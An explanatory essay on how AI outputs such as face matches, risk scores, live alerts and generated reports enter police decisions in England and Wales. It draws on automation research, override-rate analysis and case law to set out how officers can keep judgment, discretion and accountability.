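# AI as decision support in policing: how rules can keep the decision with the officer

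## Where AI outputs enter police decisions

Police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search stored photographs for a face, to estimate how likely a person is to offend again, to warn officers that a wanted person may be walking past a camera, and to draft documents. AI has no agreed definition, but *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a UK government factsheet on policing in England and Wales, gives a working definition of it as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". An *output* is what such a system gives its police user: a match, a score or ranking, an alert, or a text.

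These outputs are estimates, which is why Taka, Lawal and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales*, call the systems probabilistic. Some outputs will be wrong however good the systems become. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, accepted in a June 2026 speech, *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, that AI "will never have a zero-error rate". The harm an error does depends largely on which police decision the output feeds and what the officer does with it.

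### From report to charge

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman in an English town rings the police to report that a stranger has forced her back door, taken a laptop and threatened to come back. A neighbour's video doorbell has recorded his face.

The control room decides whether to send an officer at once, book a visit for later or deal with the matter by telephone. Then someone decides whether to investigate. A force with more reports than its detectives can handle will close some early, and the doorbell footage is a reason to keep this one open. The detective who takes it on chooses which lines of inquiry to follow, and in what order.

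Two days later a patrol sees a man who looks like the one in the footage. An officer may speak to anybody, but generally needs *reasonable suspicion* to detain and search the man. This means the officer can state specific facts that would lead a reasonable person to suspect this particular man. In the United States, reasonable suspicion permits a brief stop, but an arrest requires *probable cause*, a higher standard. Probable cause exists when the known facts would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect has committed an offence or, for a search, that evidence is in the place to be searched. English law requires reasonable grounds for suspicion for most arrests and most searches of people in the street, and an arrest must also be necessary.

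The man has threatened to return, so the police must also decide how to protect the woman. They might fit an alarm, send more patrols or help her stay elsewhere for a while, and the most harmful mistake is usually to do nothing.

Finally, the officers compile a file of statements, exhibits and summaries. In England and Wales the police can charge many minor offences themselves, but they submit more serious cases to the Crown Prosecution Service. Its lawyers decide whether there is enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction and whether a prosecution is in the public interest. The prosecutor has usually not met the witnesses and knows the case mainly from the file.

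Each of these decisions relies on the ones before it. If the detective has the wrong name, that name can become the ground for the arrest and then a line in the summary that the prosecutor reads. In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) study how a case moves through the system, focusing on large language models, which generate text from patterns in their training data. They identify 15 policing tasks that such models could perform in England and Wales, and 17 risks. Even a rare error would reach many people if a tool came into general use, because the police made more than three quarters of a million arrests in the year before the UK government's White Paper on police reform, according to that paper, *From local to national* (2026).

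### Four kinds of output

A *match* links a person or object in one record to an entry in another. In a retrospective face search, a detective submits an image, such as one from a doorbell camera, and software compares the face with custody photographs and returns the ones that resemble it most. UK police run more than 25,000 such searches a month, according to the New Statesman. Matches help police decide whom to investigate, and sometimes whom to arrest.

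Police are now trying the same technique on the street. Biometric Update's *London Met pilots NEC facial recognition on handheld devices* describes a six-month pilot in which London's Metropolitan Police is giving handheld devices to 100 trained officers. An officer photographs someone whose identity is in doubt, and the device returns the highest-ranked custody image above a set similarity threshold. The officer then assesses it, because a potential match does not by itself establish identity. Whoever sets the threshold influences that assessment, because a lower threshold returns more true matches and more false ones. An officer facing the person also has far less time to look for other evidence than a detective at a desk.

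The Metropolitan Police still makes most of its identifications from images of unknown suspects without facial recognition. Between April 2024 and March 2025 it identified 10,431 people from such images, 2,126 of them (about a fifth) through facial recognition. The New Statesman reported these figures, which the force released in response to a freedom of information request by Mike Neville. Neville is a former detective who trains officers with exceptional memories for faces, so he has an interest in the comparison.

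A *score* or *ranking* puts people, places or cases in order. *England and Wales*, a news report by the civil liberties monitoring group Statewatch, describes Corvus IOM Case, which West Yorkshire Police uses to score individuals' likelihood of reoffending. Under integrated offender management (IOM), police and probation staff jointly supervise persistent offenders, so the score presumably bears on whom they supervise most closely. Lincolnshire Police uses a tool called CESIUM to flag children at risk of exploitation, to inform decisions about protecting victims. Other software estimates the chance that an investigation of a minor assault or public order offence will succeed, which can influence whether anyone investigates. Errors at the bottom of a ranking are harder to notice than errors at the top, because an officer may never open the low-ranked records.

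A *live alert* reaches officers while the event is still happening. In live facial recognition, officers put cameras in a public place, and software compares every passing face with a watchlist and alerts nearby officers to possible matches. They have only until the person walks away to decide whether to make a stop. Police in London arrested more than 1,300 suspects with the help of this technology between January 2024 and September 2025, the New Statesman reports. Daragh Murray, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told the magazine that a single deployment ties up around 15 officers. Number plate readers produce similar alerts for vehicles.

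The newest kind of output is *generated text*. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) reports that departments from California to Hawaii are piloting tools that turn body-camera audio into police reports. Two vendors, Truleo and Axon, have claimed that AI assistance cuts the time spent on reports by 80 to 90 per cent. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* questions whether the savings are real and notes that most departments have no staff with the AI expertise to check.

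In England and Wales the text reaches the charging decision more directly. The National Police Chiefs' Council's statement *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026) lists a tool that prepares and quality-checks case files to support faster charging decisions. Evdoxia Taka, one of the researchers who mapped the tools in use, told Statewatch that a system might inadvertently add something to a witness statement and make a weak case look stronger. A suspect could then be charged when the right outcome was no further action. Thorne's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* reports that the head of the national AI centre has told forces to pause some uses, including the preparation of court statements, because of concern about accuracy.

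### The present scale

PROBabLE Futures, a four-year university project, has produced the fullest count of AI tools in the criminal justice system of England and Wales. Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026) announced in June that the project had found 70 tools deployed, on trial or under development. Statewatch reports that police forces and the agencies that handle prosecution, prison and probation were using at least 27 of them and had trialled another 27. About 40 per cent of the tools use generative AI for at least one task. Forces buy and build tools separately, so the researchers very likely missed some.

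The government wants some of this separate buying and testing to be done nationally. On 10 June 2026 it launched PoliceAI, a national centre that tests AI tools and helps all 43 forces in England and Wales adopt them. The College of Policing, the professional body for the police, hosts the centre, which has around 50 staff. PoliceAI does not run the tools in daily operations, and chief officers still decide whether their forces use them.

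PoliceAI's budget is £75 million over three years, according to the UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, an amount that Jones called a minimum. Jacques (2026), in *New national AI centre ‘will drive innovation’ across forces*, wrote in January of a £115 million centre, and the New Statesman later used the same figure. But the UK government factsheet shows that £115 million is the three-year total for all AI and automation in the White Paper. Roughly £40 million of it pays for everything besides the centre, including software that redacts video, automated clerical work, help with non-emergency calls and 40 more live facial recognition units. A separate £26 million for a national facial recognition system brings the total to £141 million.

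The centre's first large pilots will run in up to 10 forces during 2026–27. Officers will use AI to sort and summarise digital evidence and to help with disclosure, the duty to tell the defence about material that might assist it. The UK government plans to extend the tools to every force in 2027. It points to early trials, including a kidnapping case in which officers got through 800 hours of footage in three hours and obtained an early guilty plea. A case chosen for a launch is weak evidence of typical performance, and the government named the year of the national rollout before the pilots had produced results. It also promises independent tests of the models for accuracy and bias. These tests are useful, but officers may still accept the mistakes of a model that passes them.

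American figures measure something different, the share of agencies that use a type of tool. WCMU (2025), a public radio station in Michigan, reported on a University of Michigan study in which 26 per cent of the state's sheriffs and police chiefs said their agency used automated number plate readers. Ten per cent reported facial recognition and 3 per cent AI or other predictive tools. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) gives a much higher figure, stating that 83 per cent of the agencies at a roundtable in San Francisco had formally deployed at least one AI tool. Only 13 agencies attended, all by invitation and most from the West Coast, and Microsoft paid for the event. (No whole number of agencies out of 13 comes to 83 per cent, so the institute may have counted participants.) The Michigan survey is the better guide to ordinary departments,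 at least in Michigan in 2025.

Federal agencies have moved faster. The FBI had 19 uses for AI in 2024 and roughly doubled that number in 2025, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. Nine of the uses, including facial recognition, count as high-impact, and the FBI had not yet completed the required assessments of bias, safety and performance.

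### The human in the loop

Police leaders usually respond to worries about error by promising that a person will decide. This arrangement, in which a person must act before an output takes effect, is commonly called a *human in the loop*. In its statement on PoliceAI, the NPCC promises safeguards that "ensure human judgement and decision-making remain central", but doesn't describe them. Jones called AI a tool that is "never here to replace" police officers. According to the New Statesman's summary, the government's code of practice on surveillance cameras requires human intervention before any facial recognition result leads to a decision that affects an individual.

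All of this establishes that a person will be involved at some point. The National Policing Institute argues that human oversight is "a design question, not a policy declaration", and that an agency has to decide where in the process the review happens, who is responsible when an output is wrong, and how the reviewer documents the check.

In the burglary case, the person in the loop could be a specialist who compares the doorbell image with the custody photograph feature by feature, or the arresting officer, who has only a name and an address from a colleague. It is also unclear who is responsible. The UK government factsheet leaves operational decisions on outputs to chief officers, but a chief constable will not be looking at the two photographs, and the factsheet names nobody below that rank. The Metropolitan Police will keep an audit log of searches and results in its handheld pilot.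 Such a log can show that an officer accepted a match, but not necessarily what the officer compared before accepting it.

The phrase also doesn't specify what the reviewer must check the output against, how long the check should take or whether the reviewer is really free to reject it. Neville complained to the New Statesman that a force can give any officer basic training and have them sign off a match. The time needed for checking is a particular difficulty because the argument for these tools is that they save time. PoliceAI aims to save at least 6 million hours a year, which the government equates to 3,000 officers, but Thorne points out that some of the time saved is lost if someone has to verify every significant claim in a generated document.

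The National Policing Institute expects oversight to exist in name only as staff grow used to a tool. One participant at its roundtable described outputs that passed through the system without scrutiny, although nobody had chosen to stop reviewing them. This single anonymous account doesn't show how often that happens, but it does show why having a reviewer isn't enough to determine whether an output supports the officer's decision or replaces it. There is a human in the loop whether an officer studies two photographs for ten minutes or clicks "accept" on fifty matches in a row.

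## Decision support and decision replacement: how to tell them apart

Two officers can use the same software under the same policy and still differ in how much its output determines what they do next. Researchers who study automation divide decisions into stages to make such differences easier to see.

### Stages and levels of automation

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four kinds of work that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each to a different degree, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

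A police number plate reader acquires information, because it records vehicles that no officer has looked at. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham Constabulary in north-east England introduced in 2017, analysed information by sorting suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. To illustrate the other two stages, suppose a force's software recommends closing any burglary report that detectives have less than a 10 per cent chance of solving. That software selects a decision. If it also emails the victim to say the case is closed, it carries the decision out.

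In practice, tools don't always stay within one stage. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) quotes observers who said HART's scores guided decisions on whether to charge suspects or release them onto a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint. HART's categories were a form of analysis, but if officers read "moderate" as "offer the programme", the category selects the decision, even though the software hasn't changed.

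The degree of automation matters most when the machine helps to select the decision. An older scale by Sheridan and Verplank, reproduced in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), has ten levels. At level 2, the computer offers a complete set of options, and at level 3 it narrows them to a few. Above that, it proposes a single option, and at a higher level it also carries out that option if a person approves. At level 10, it acts without consulting anyone.

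*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) concludes from earlier research that automating the other three stages brings more benefits and fewer problems than automating the decision. This does not mean that a force can safely automate everything except the decision, because automating the earlier stages can leave the officer with very little to decide. As the EDPS points out, a recommendation already contains smaller choices, such as which data are relevant.

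Automating one stage also changes the work that remains. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* summarises Dekker and Woods's objection that lists of automation levels assume technology can simply take a person's place. A detective who used to search for a suspect and now checks a name on a screen has a different job, even if she alone still decides whom to arrest.

### The two definitions

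In *decision support*, an officer uses a tool's output as one input to a decision, can decide differently, and does so when the output is wrong. In *decision replacement*, the output settles what happens, whether or not a person formally approves it. Both terms describe how a tool is used, so the same product can support decisions in a unit that has time to check its outputs and replace decisions in a unit that doesn't.

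Formal approval doesn't affect whether a decision counts as replacement, because an officer can sign something without thinking about it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) allows for actions determined by a person, by the automated module, or by both together, and an officer might press the final key in all three cases. The EDPS similarly argues that if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, which Wagner (2019) called "quasi-automation". It proposes that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume automation and design its oversight accordingly, though it doesn't class every recommendation system as automated decision-making.

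This is a sensible precaution, but heavy reliance doesn't prove that a tool has replaced anyone's decision. The EDPS describes HART as a case in which officers frequently followed the tool's recommendations, but careful officers would also have done so if the recommendations were usually right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, notes that agreement alone doesn't show when the person was correct or how the advice influenced them.

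Whether an AI system supports or replaces an officer's decision depends on what the officer would have done if the output had been wrong. Nobody can observe that in a single case, but a force can check whether its officers have the authority and information to decide differently from the output and, over many cases, whether they do so when they should.

### Authority to decide otherwise

An officer has authority to decide otherwise if they may reject the output and can do so without fear of punishment, so a "reject" button alone is not enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) includes both parts among its conditions for effective oversight: the system must give people a means of intervening, and they must be free to use it.

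Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of help. Advisers could formally override the category. But according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

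Requiring people to ask permission does not necessarily have the same effect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. A risk tool marked some reports as "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Workers still left about a third of these reports uninvestigated.

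Police officers are probably under more pressure to accept a tool's recommendation than to override it. An officer who releases a flagged suspect will have to explain that decision if the suspect then hurts someone, while an officer who followed the tool can blame the tool. Anyone assessing a written power to override should therefore ask what happens to the officers who use it.

### Information beyond the output

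An officer who is free to disagree also needs grounds for disagreeing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise separates intervention, the power to stop, override or modify what a system does, from monitoring, which depends on what the overseer can notice and understand.

The EDPS quotes an objection to asking people to monitor machines at all. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. If an officer has the same data as the software and is worse at analysing it, her review will add little. The best reply is that an officer often has information that isn't in the software's data.

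The Allegheny hotline provides some evidence for this reply. A fault in the tool caused some database queries to return zeros, so workers saw the wrong score for some families, but they still had the call itself and the original records. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 out of 20, workers sent almost 60 per cent of reports for investigation if the fault had made the score too low, compared with about 30 per cent of the other reports in that range. They seem to have chosen well, because once investigators had visited, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low and only 15 per cent of the others.

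De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the workers' access to the call and the records. They add that the workers had learned to do the job before the tool existed, so recruits who have always worked with a score might not do as well. The researchers were analysing past records and couldn't test either explanation.

The additional information must also be *corroboration*, which means evidence for a conclusion that does not derive from the output. In the burglary case, a colleague's message naming the suspect adds nothing if the colleague got the name from the face search. A confidence score or a generated explanation may help an officer notice a weak match, but it isn't corroboration because it comes from the same system as the match. A neighbour who recognises the man without having heard about the match would provide corroboration.

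### Departing from the output when it is wrong

Officers with authority and information can catch errors, but they may not. To find out, a force might look at its override rate, the share of outputs that officers reject. This rate is not enough, as an example with invented numbers shows.

A tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. An officer who followed all of them would make 100 wrong decisions. Officer A overrides 5 per cent of the recommendations, regardless of whether they are right. She corrects 5 of the wrong ones but also reverses 45 of the right ones, which leaves 95 + 45 = 140 wrong decisions, more than if she had followed the tool every time. Officer B overrides 50 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 18 of the 900 right ones, which leaves 50 + 18 = 68 wrong decisions.

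| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong outputs (out of 100) | 5 (5%) | 50 (50%) |
| Overrides of right outputs (out of 900) | 45 (5%) | 18 (2%) |
| All overrides (out of 1,000) | 50 (5%) | 68 (6.8%) |
| Difference between the override rates on wrong and right outputs | 0 points | 48 points |
| Wrong decisions | 140 | 68 |

(The number 68 appears twice for Officer B because he catches exactly half of the wrong outputs.)

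An inspector can distinguish the two officers by comparing how often each overrides wrong outputs with how often each overrides right ones. Their overall override rates, 5 per cent and 6.8 per cent, would make them look much alike. For Officer A the difference between the rates on wrong and right outputs is zero, because she is no more likely to reject an output when it is wrong. She follows the outputs in all but a random 5 per cent of her cases.

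This way of measuring comes from signal detection theory, the study of how well people distinguish a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treating an inaccurate or unfair output as the signal. The theory distinguishes between how well a person can tell right advice from wrong and how readily they accept advice in general.

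The override rates for wrong and for correct AI advice are informative only when read together. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments. When AI advice contradicted people's own view, they rejected it 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong and 66 per cent of the time if it was right. The 80 per cent figure alone would therefore overstate how well they told wrong advice from right.

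A positive difference shows that an officer can distinguish right outputs from wrong ones to some extent. It doesn't show that the officer's review reduces the number of errors. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the override rate on wrong outputs and *f* the override rate on right outputs. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is smaller than *e*, the tool's own error rate, only if *h*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. In the example, where *e* is 0.1, an officer must override wrong outputs more than nine times as often as right ones to improve on the tool. Officer B does so 25 times as often. Suppose an Officer C overrides 20 per cent of the wrong outputs and 5 per cent of the right ones. Despite this 15-point difference, she makes 80 + 45 = 125 wrong decisions, compared with the tool's 100. If the tool were right 99 per cent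 of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 99. The more accurate the tool, the harder it is for an officer to improve on it, so replacement can produce fewer errors than poor review. The accuracy of a use does not determine whether it counts as replacement.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. For their overrides to improve on the AI's accuracy, participants had to override wrong advice at more than three times the rate at which they overrode right advice. They overrode about 39 per cent of the wrong advice and 28 per cent of the right advice, a ratio of about 1.4. They were right in 62 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on how much the screen showed them, so they would have done better to accept all the advice. The people who saw the most detail were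 the most accurate because they agreed with the AI more often, but they didn't catch more of its mistakes. Judging used-car prices is a poor guide to how well police officers would do, but a force could also see accuracy rise and wrongly conclude that its officers were checking the advice.

The Allegheny workers showed some ability to tell wrong scores from correct ones. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports marked "mandatory", but only 57 per cent of those marked that way because of the fault. "Wrong" here means only that the displayed score differed from the one a working tool would have produced, so a child with a wrong score could still have been in danger.

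This test is hard to apply to police work for three reasons. First, it counts all errors equally, although arresting the wrong man is much worse than knocking on his door. Second, it requires someone to know which outputs were wrong, and police often never find out, especially in cases they have closed. To find out, a force would have to reinvestigate a sample of cases or mix in test cases with known answers. Third, the definition of support doesn't specify a minimum difference between the two override rates. Officer A's use is replacement and Officer B's is support, but a force that wants a precise boundary between the two has to set it itself.

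### Three thought experiments

Suppose the face search in the burglary case returns ten custody photographs and the burglar isn't among them, because he has never been in custody. The detective can compare the photographs with the doorbell footage and is free to reject all ten. If she decides that none matches well enough and returns to her other lines of inquiry, the search has supported her decision. If she looks for the best of the ten, she is judging only among those ten, and the software has ruled out everyone else.

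The shortlist is at level 3 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the person sees only a few of the options, so the tests must apply to the whole list as well as to each photograph. "None of these" must be an acceptable answer, and the detective needs some way to find suspects who aren't on the list. A log of the photographs she accepted and rejected would not show that the right one was missing.

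Suppose a camera alert reaches an officer five seconds before a man disappears into a crowd. The officer is allowed to ignore the alert. He could learn much more by asking the man's name or radioing a colleague, but five seconds is too little time for either. Officers need time to use their authority and the information available to them, so the EDPS asks organisations to give reviewers sufficient time.

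Whether this alert replaces the officer's decision depends on what he does with his five seconds. If he arrests the man at once, he is relying only on the alert and a glance at a face, so the alert has effectively replaced his decision. If he walks over and asks a question, the alert has led only to a conversation, and he decides whether to detain the man after hearing the answer.

In the last case, a supervisor approves or rejects recommendations on a screen that shows only a risk score. She has full authority but no other information. Even so, her overrides need not be as random as Officer A's. Suppose the tool recommends action at any score of 70 or above, and she has noticed that its mistakes cluster just above 70. If she rejects every recommendation with a score below 75, she will override wrong outputs more often than right ones, and her record will look good. But she has only raised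 the threshold from 70 to 75, which a programmer could do without her. She has not examined any individual case, and the score still determines what happens to each person.

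## Judgment, discretion and accountability: why the decision belongs to an officer

The reasons for having an officer make the decision, and not a programmer, go beyond accuracy. The usual argument is that replacing the officer removes three separate things: professional judgment, discretion and accountability. *Professional judgment* is an officer's own assessment of the facts and options, for which the officer can give reasons. *Discretion* is the legal freedom to choose among lawful courses of action, including doing nothing. An officer might judge that a boy stole a bicycle, use her discretion to take him home instead of arresting him, and be accountable for that choice if he steals another one the same night.

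### Whose suspicion makes an arrest lawful

Under English law, the power of arrest depends on what the arresting officer knows and thinks. The leading case is *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996), which concerned an arrest after a murder in Northern Ireland and was decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Four informants, none of whom knew about the others, had named Gerard O'Hara. According to a later European judgment, reproduced by lagen.nu, Special Branch passed the intelligence to a detective superintendent, who briefed an inspector, who briefed the constable who arrested O'Hara in December 1985.

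The law let a constable arrest anyone he had reasonable grounds to suspect of involvement in terrorism. Counsel for the chief constable argued that a superior's order to arrest was itself a reasonable ground. The Lords disagreed, because Parliament had given the power to the constable who makes the arrest and made him answerable for it. He therefore needed his own basis for suspicion, such as an informer's report (Magrath, 1996, *Law Report*). Both sides accepted that a bare request from a junior colleague would not be enough, and Lord Steyn saw no reason seniority should change that.

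O'Hara still lost. His barrister had chosen not to question the constable about the briefing, and the trial judge inferred from limited evidence that the briefing had contained enough detail. The European Court of Human Rights, in *O'Hara v. the United Kingdom* (2001), also accepted that the suspicion was reasonable.

An officer can base an arrest on information from other people, under rules the Court of Appeal set out in *The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v Mohamed Raissi* (2008). The officer must actually suspect the person, and a reasonable observer with the same information must be able to agree. The information can be hearsay or an anonymous tip, and it can turn out to be false, but facts that only a colleague knows don't count. Police had arrested Mohamed Raissi ten days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and held him for four and a half days. The trial judge found that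 the arresting detective had no reasonable grounds, and the Court of Appeal agreed that an officer can't rely on the belief that his superiors probably knew more. By the same logic, an officer can't justify an arrest by assuming that the software had good data.

### Is an output a briefing or an order?

Unlike an order, a briefing gives an officer facts to assess. The closest precedent for an AI output is *Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire Police*, decided in 2001. Officers stopped a car because of its damaged windscreen, and a routine check on the police computer returned a warning that the occupant might have a gun. Police arrested, handcuffed and searched a passenger, found no weapon and let him go. A judge awarded him £10,000 because nobody had shown that whoever entered the warning had good grounds for it. According to the Law Gazette's *Tort*, the Court of Appeal overturned the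 award, holding that the warning could justify the arrest without such proof. But the court also said that an arresting officer can never be a "mere conduit" for somebody else.

On this reasoning, an output resembles a briefing if it gives the officer something to assess. In the burglary case, the face match is like a briefing if the detective sends the patrol both photographs and explains that software picked one out as similar. If the patrol receives only a name and the words "arrest on sight", the match has become an order. A red label reading "high risk" is harder to classify, because it gives the officer some information but doesn't show which facts produced it.

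The comparison with *Hough* is limited because a person had some reason to enter that warning, whereas a face search can return its nearest candidates even when the right man isn't in the database. In *O'Hara*, Lord Hope said that the reasonableness of a suspicion depends on the source of the information and its context, so what the officer knows about a tool's reliability ought to matter. The officer also needs to know how uncertain the particular result is. In *Alexis Karalis v Chief Constable of Derbyshire Constabulary*, a witness said he was only "50% certain" about a photograph. The next day the senior investigating officer, who had other evidence too, circulated an entry on the police computer. An officer reading an entry like that can weigh the witness's doubt only if its author included it.

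Even read carefully, these cases require little of the officer. The Court of Appeal described the threshold for reasonable suspicion as low. In *Castorina v Chief Constable of Surrey* (1988), which the UK Police Law Blog quotes, the court held that inquiries an officer could have made before the arrest are irrelevant to whether she had reasonable cause for suspicion. The patrol might therefore arrest the man in the photograph without first asking the neighbour whether she recognises him, and still have reasonable suspicion. *O'Hara* requires the officer to have grounds but not to test them. An officer could meet that requirement in every case and still accept every wrong match, so arrest law doesn't ensure that the AI only supports her decision.

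### Suspicion of an individual

American law generally requires *individualized suspicion* for a stop or an arrest, which means the facts must point to a particular person and not merely to a group he belongs to. A risk score fits this requirement badly because it describes a group. Oswald (2018), in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, quotes *State v Loomis* (2016), in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin said that such a score compares information about an individual with data on a similar group, and doesn't predict the specific likelihood that he will reoffend. *Loomis* was about sentencing, where the court already knows who committed the crime, so it doesn't decide what an officer may do on the street.

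Researchers disagree about how far a group statistic can support a conclusion about one person. Melissa Hamilton, a legal scholar whom Oswald cites, calls the step from group to individual "a precarious adventure fraught with errors" and says that many judges don't notice they are taking it. Richard Berk, a statistician who builds forecasting tools, is less troubled by it and would include shoe size in a model if it helped to predict reoffending, even without knowing why it did. He describes the people his tool rates as low risk only as "good bets", though decisions about the future may never have a firmer basis than that.

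The best argument for Berk's position is that human suspicion also depends on generalisations. An officer who sees a man running from a broken window at three in the morning suspects him because of what she believes about people who do that. If her rough generalisation can count towards suspicion, it seems odd to exclude one that somebody has measured.

But the officer has seen the running man do something that connects him with a particular crime, whereas a high risk score doesn't make that connection. Suppose a tool puts another man in a group of whom 60 per cent reoffend within two years. Even if that figure is exactly right, it gives a detective no reason to think that this man forced the woman's back door on Tuesday. A face match links one man to one event, however weakly, so it can contribute to individualized suspicion, which a general risk score can hardly supply alone. The score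 may still be useful in deciding how closely to supervise someone already on probation, since that decision doesn't depend on suspecting him of a new offence.

### The freedom not to act

Reasonable suspicion allows an officer to make an arrest but doesn't oblige her to. Under *Castorina*, a court that finds reasonable suspicion then asks whether she used her discretion rationally. Fraser Sampson, a former UK Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, recalls a definition by Lord Scarman, who investigated the 1981 disorders in Brixton. Scarman called discretion "the art of suiting action to circumstance", as Sampson writes in *Should police AI have discretion?*

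English administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, has two rules that protect this freedom. A body must not *fetter* its discretion by following a policy so rigidly that it ignores the individual case. It may have a general policy, but it must remain willing to listen to someone who says the policy shouldn't apply. It also must not *delegate* a decision to someone who has no legal power to make it. A body can break this second rule without formally handing over the decision, and Oswald mentions a case in which a Home Secretary had acted as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice.

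Oswald applies both rules to algorithms. If staff rely unthinkingly on a tool their force built, the force may be fettering its discretion. If an outside company built or runs the tool, the force may be delegating the decision illegally. Either way, the question is whether anybody in the force is making a genuine choice.

To make a genuine choice, an officer must consider facts that the tool doesn't have. When Oswald wrote, Durham's HART used only data from the force's own systems, with no records from neighbouring forces or the Police National Computer. A custody officer might know that a suspect has just found a job or has a serious mental illness. Developers could add some of these facts to a model, but Oswald argues that turning a family relationship into a number would lose detail, and that there will always be someone with a relevant circumstance that the tool wasn't trained on.

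The tool may also predict something other than what the officer has to decide. After charging someone, a custody officer in England and Wales may in some cases keep the person in detention if there are reasonable grounds to believe it is necessary to prevent an offence. A forecast of reoffending is relevant, but it doesn't show that detention is necessary. Oswald imagines a woman whom a tool rates as medium risk and an officer releases on bail because she has strong family ties and a plan to deal with her drug problem. If she reoffends, that doesn't prove the officer was wrong. Under College of Policing guidance, the test is whether a decision was reasonable in the circumstances at the time, and the same test should apply whether the officer followed the tool or rejected it.

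Oswald argues from older cases about ministers and local authorities. She cites no judgment in which a court found that police had fettered their discretion by following a score. She predicted a challenge "sooner rather than later" if public bodies started to insist that staff follow predictions. Such a claim could be hard to prove, because a force can point to the officer's signature and say that the officer considered everything.

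The law on arrest is clearer because the discretion belongs to the constable personally. The Court of Appeal quoted an earlier judge's statement that chief constables can't order an officer to do something that is lawful only if the officer has reasonable cause for suspicion. That objection would apply to a force that told its officers to arrest everyone whose face matched above a certain score, however accurate its software was.

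### Who answers, who is liable and who can put it right

The person who *answers* for a decision explains it to people entitled to an explanation, such as the suspect, a supervisor or a court. The person who is *liable* for it bears the legal consequences. The person who can *correct* it has the power to undo the harm and stop it from happening again. These are often different people.

Suppose the face search in the burglary case picks out the wrong man and a patrol officer arrests him. She can explain what the detective told her and why she believed it, but not why the software ranked that photograph first. English administrative law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but Oswald argues that people who rely on an algorithm should be able to explain their reasoning, including why they followed its recommendation if they disagreed with it. The officer can correct part of the mistake by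 asking for the man's release, but she can't change the threshold or remove his photograph from the database.

A supervisor's responsibility depends on whether he informed the officer or commanded her. The High Court made this distinction in *Gary Wimblett v The Chief Constable of Lancashire Constabulary* (2026). A Lancashire constable, with an inspector's authorisation, had circulated a wanted notice for a man accused of breaching a court order. Less than four weeks later, an officer in Devon arrested him. Police held him for about 16 hours, then drove him to Blackpool, and eventually took no further action. He sued the force that had issued the notice, but not the one that had arrested him.

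Mrs Justice Dias distinguished between ordering an arrest and providing information that leads to one. Someone who gives a direct order that leaves the arresting officer no room for judgment is effectively making the arrest himself and can be liable even if he acted in good faith. Someone who just provides information is liable only if there was some "wilful culpability", such as deliberately misleading the officer. An arresting officer who had honest and reasonable grounds isn't liable, even if the information was "downright untrue".

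Together, these rules could leave an innocent man with nobody to sue for false imprisonment, because the detective passed on the match in good faith and the patrol officer reasonably believed it. He might still have another claim, for example under data-protection law. A force can therefore truthfully say that an officer made the decision, even though neither she nor anyone else is liable for the mistake.

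The chief constable is liable for wrongful acts that officers commit in the course of their work, but the chief's larger responsibility is for decisions made before the arrest. The chief decides whether the force uses the tool, how many people check its matches and how much time they have, and can also suspend it. The supplier is usually the only one of the four that can retrain the model, yet it is the least exposed to a claim of this kind. Under the High Court's test, a company that sold face-matching software in good faith would probably not have procured anybody's arrest. The force would have to rely mainly on its contract to make the supplier investigate and fix errors.

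The public doesn't necessarily blame whoever is legally responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the human nearest to an accident even if that person had little control over the system. The term compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed and managed it.

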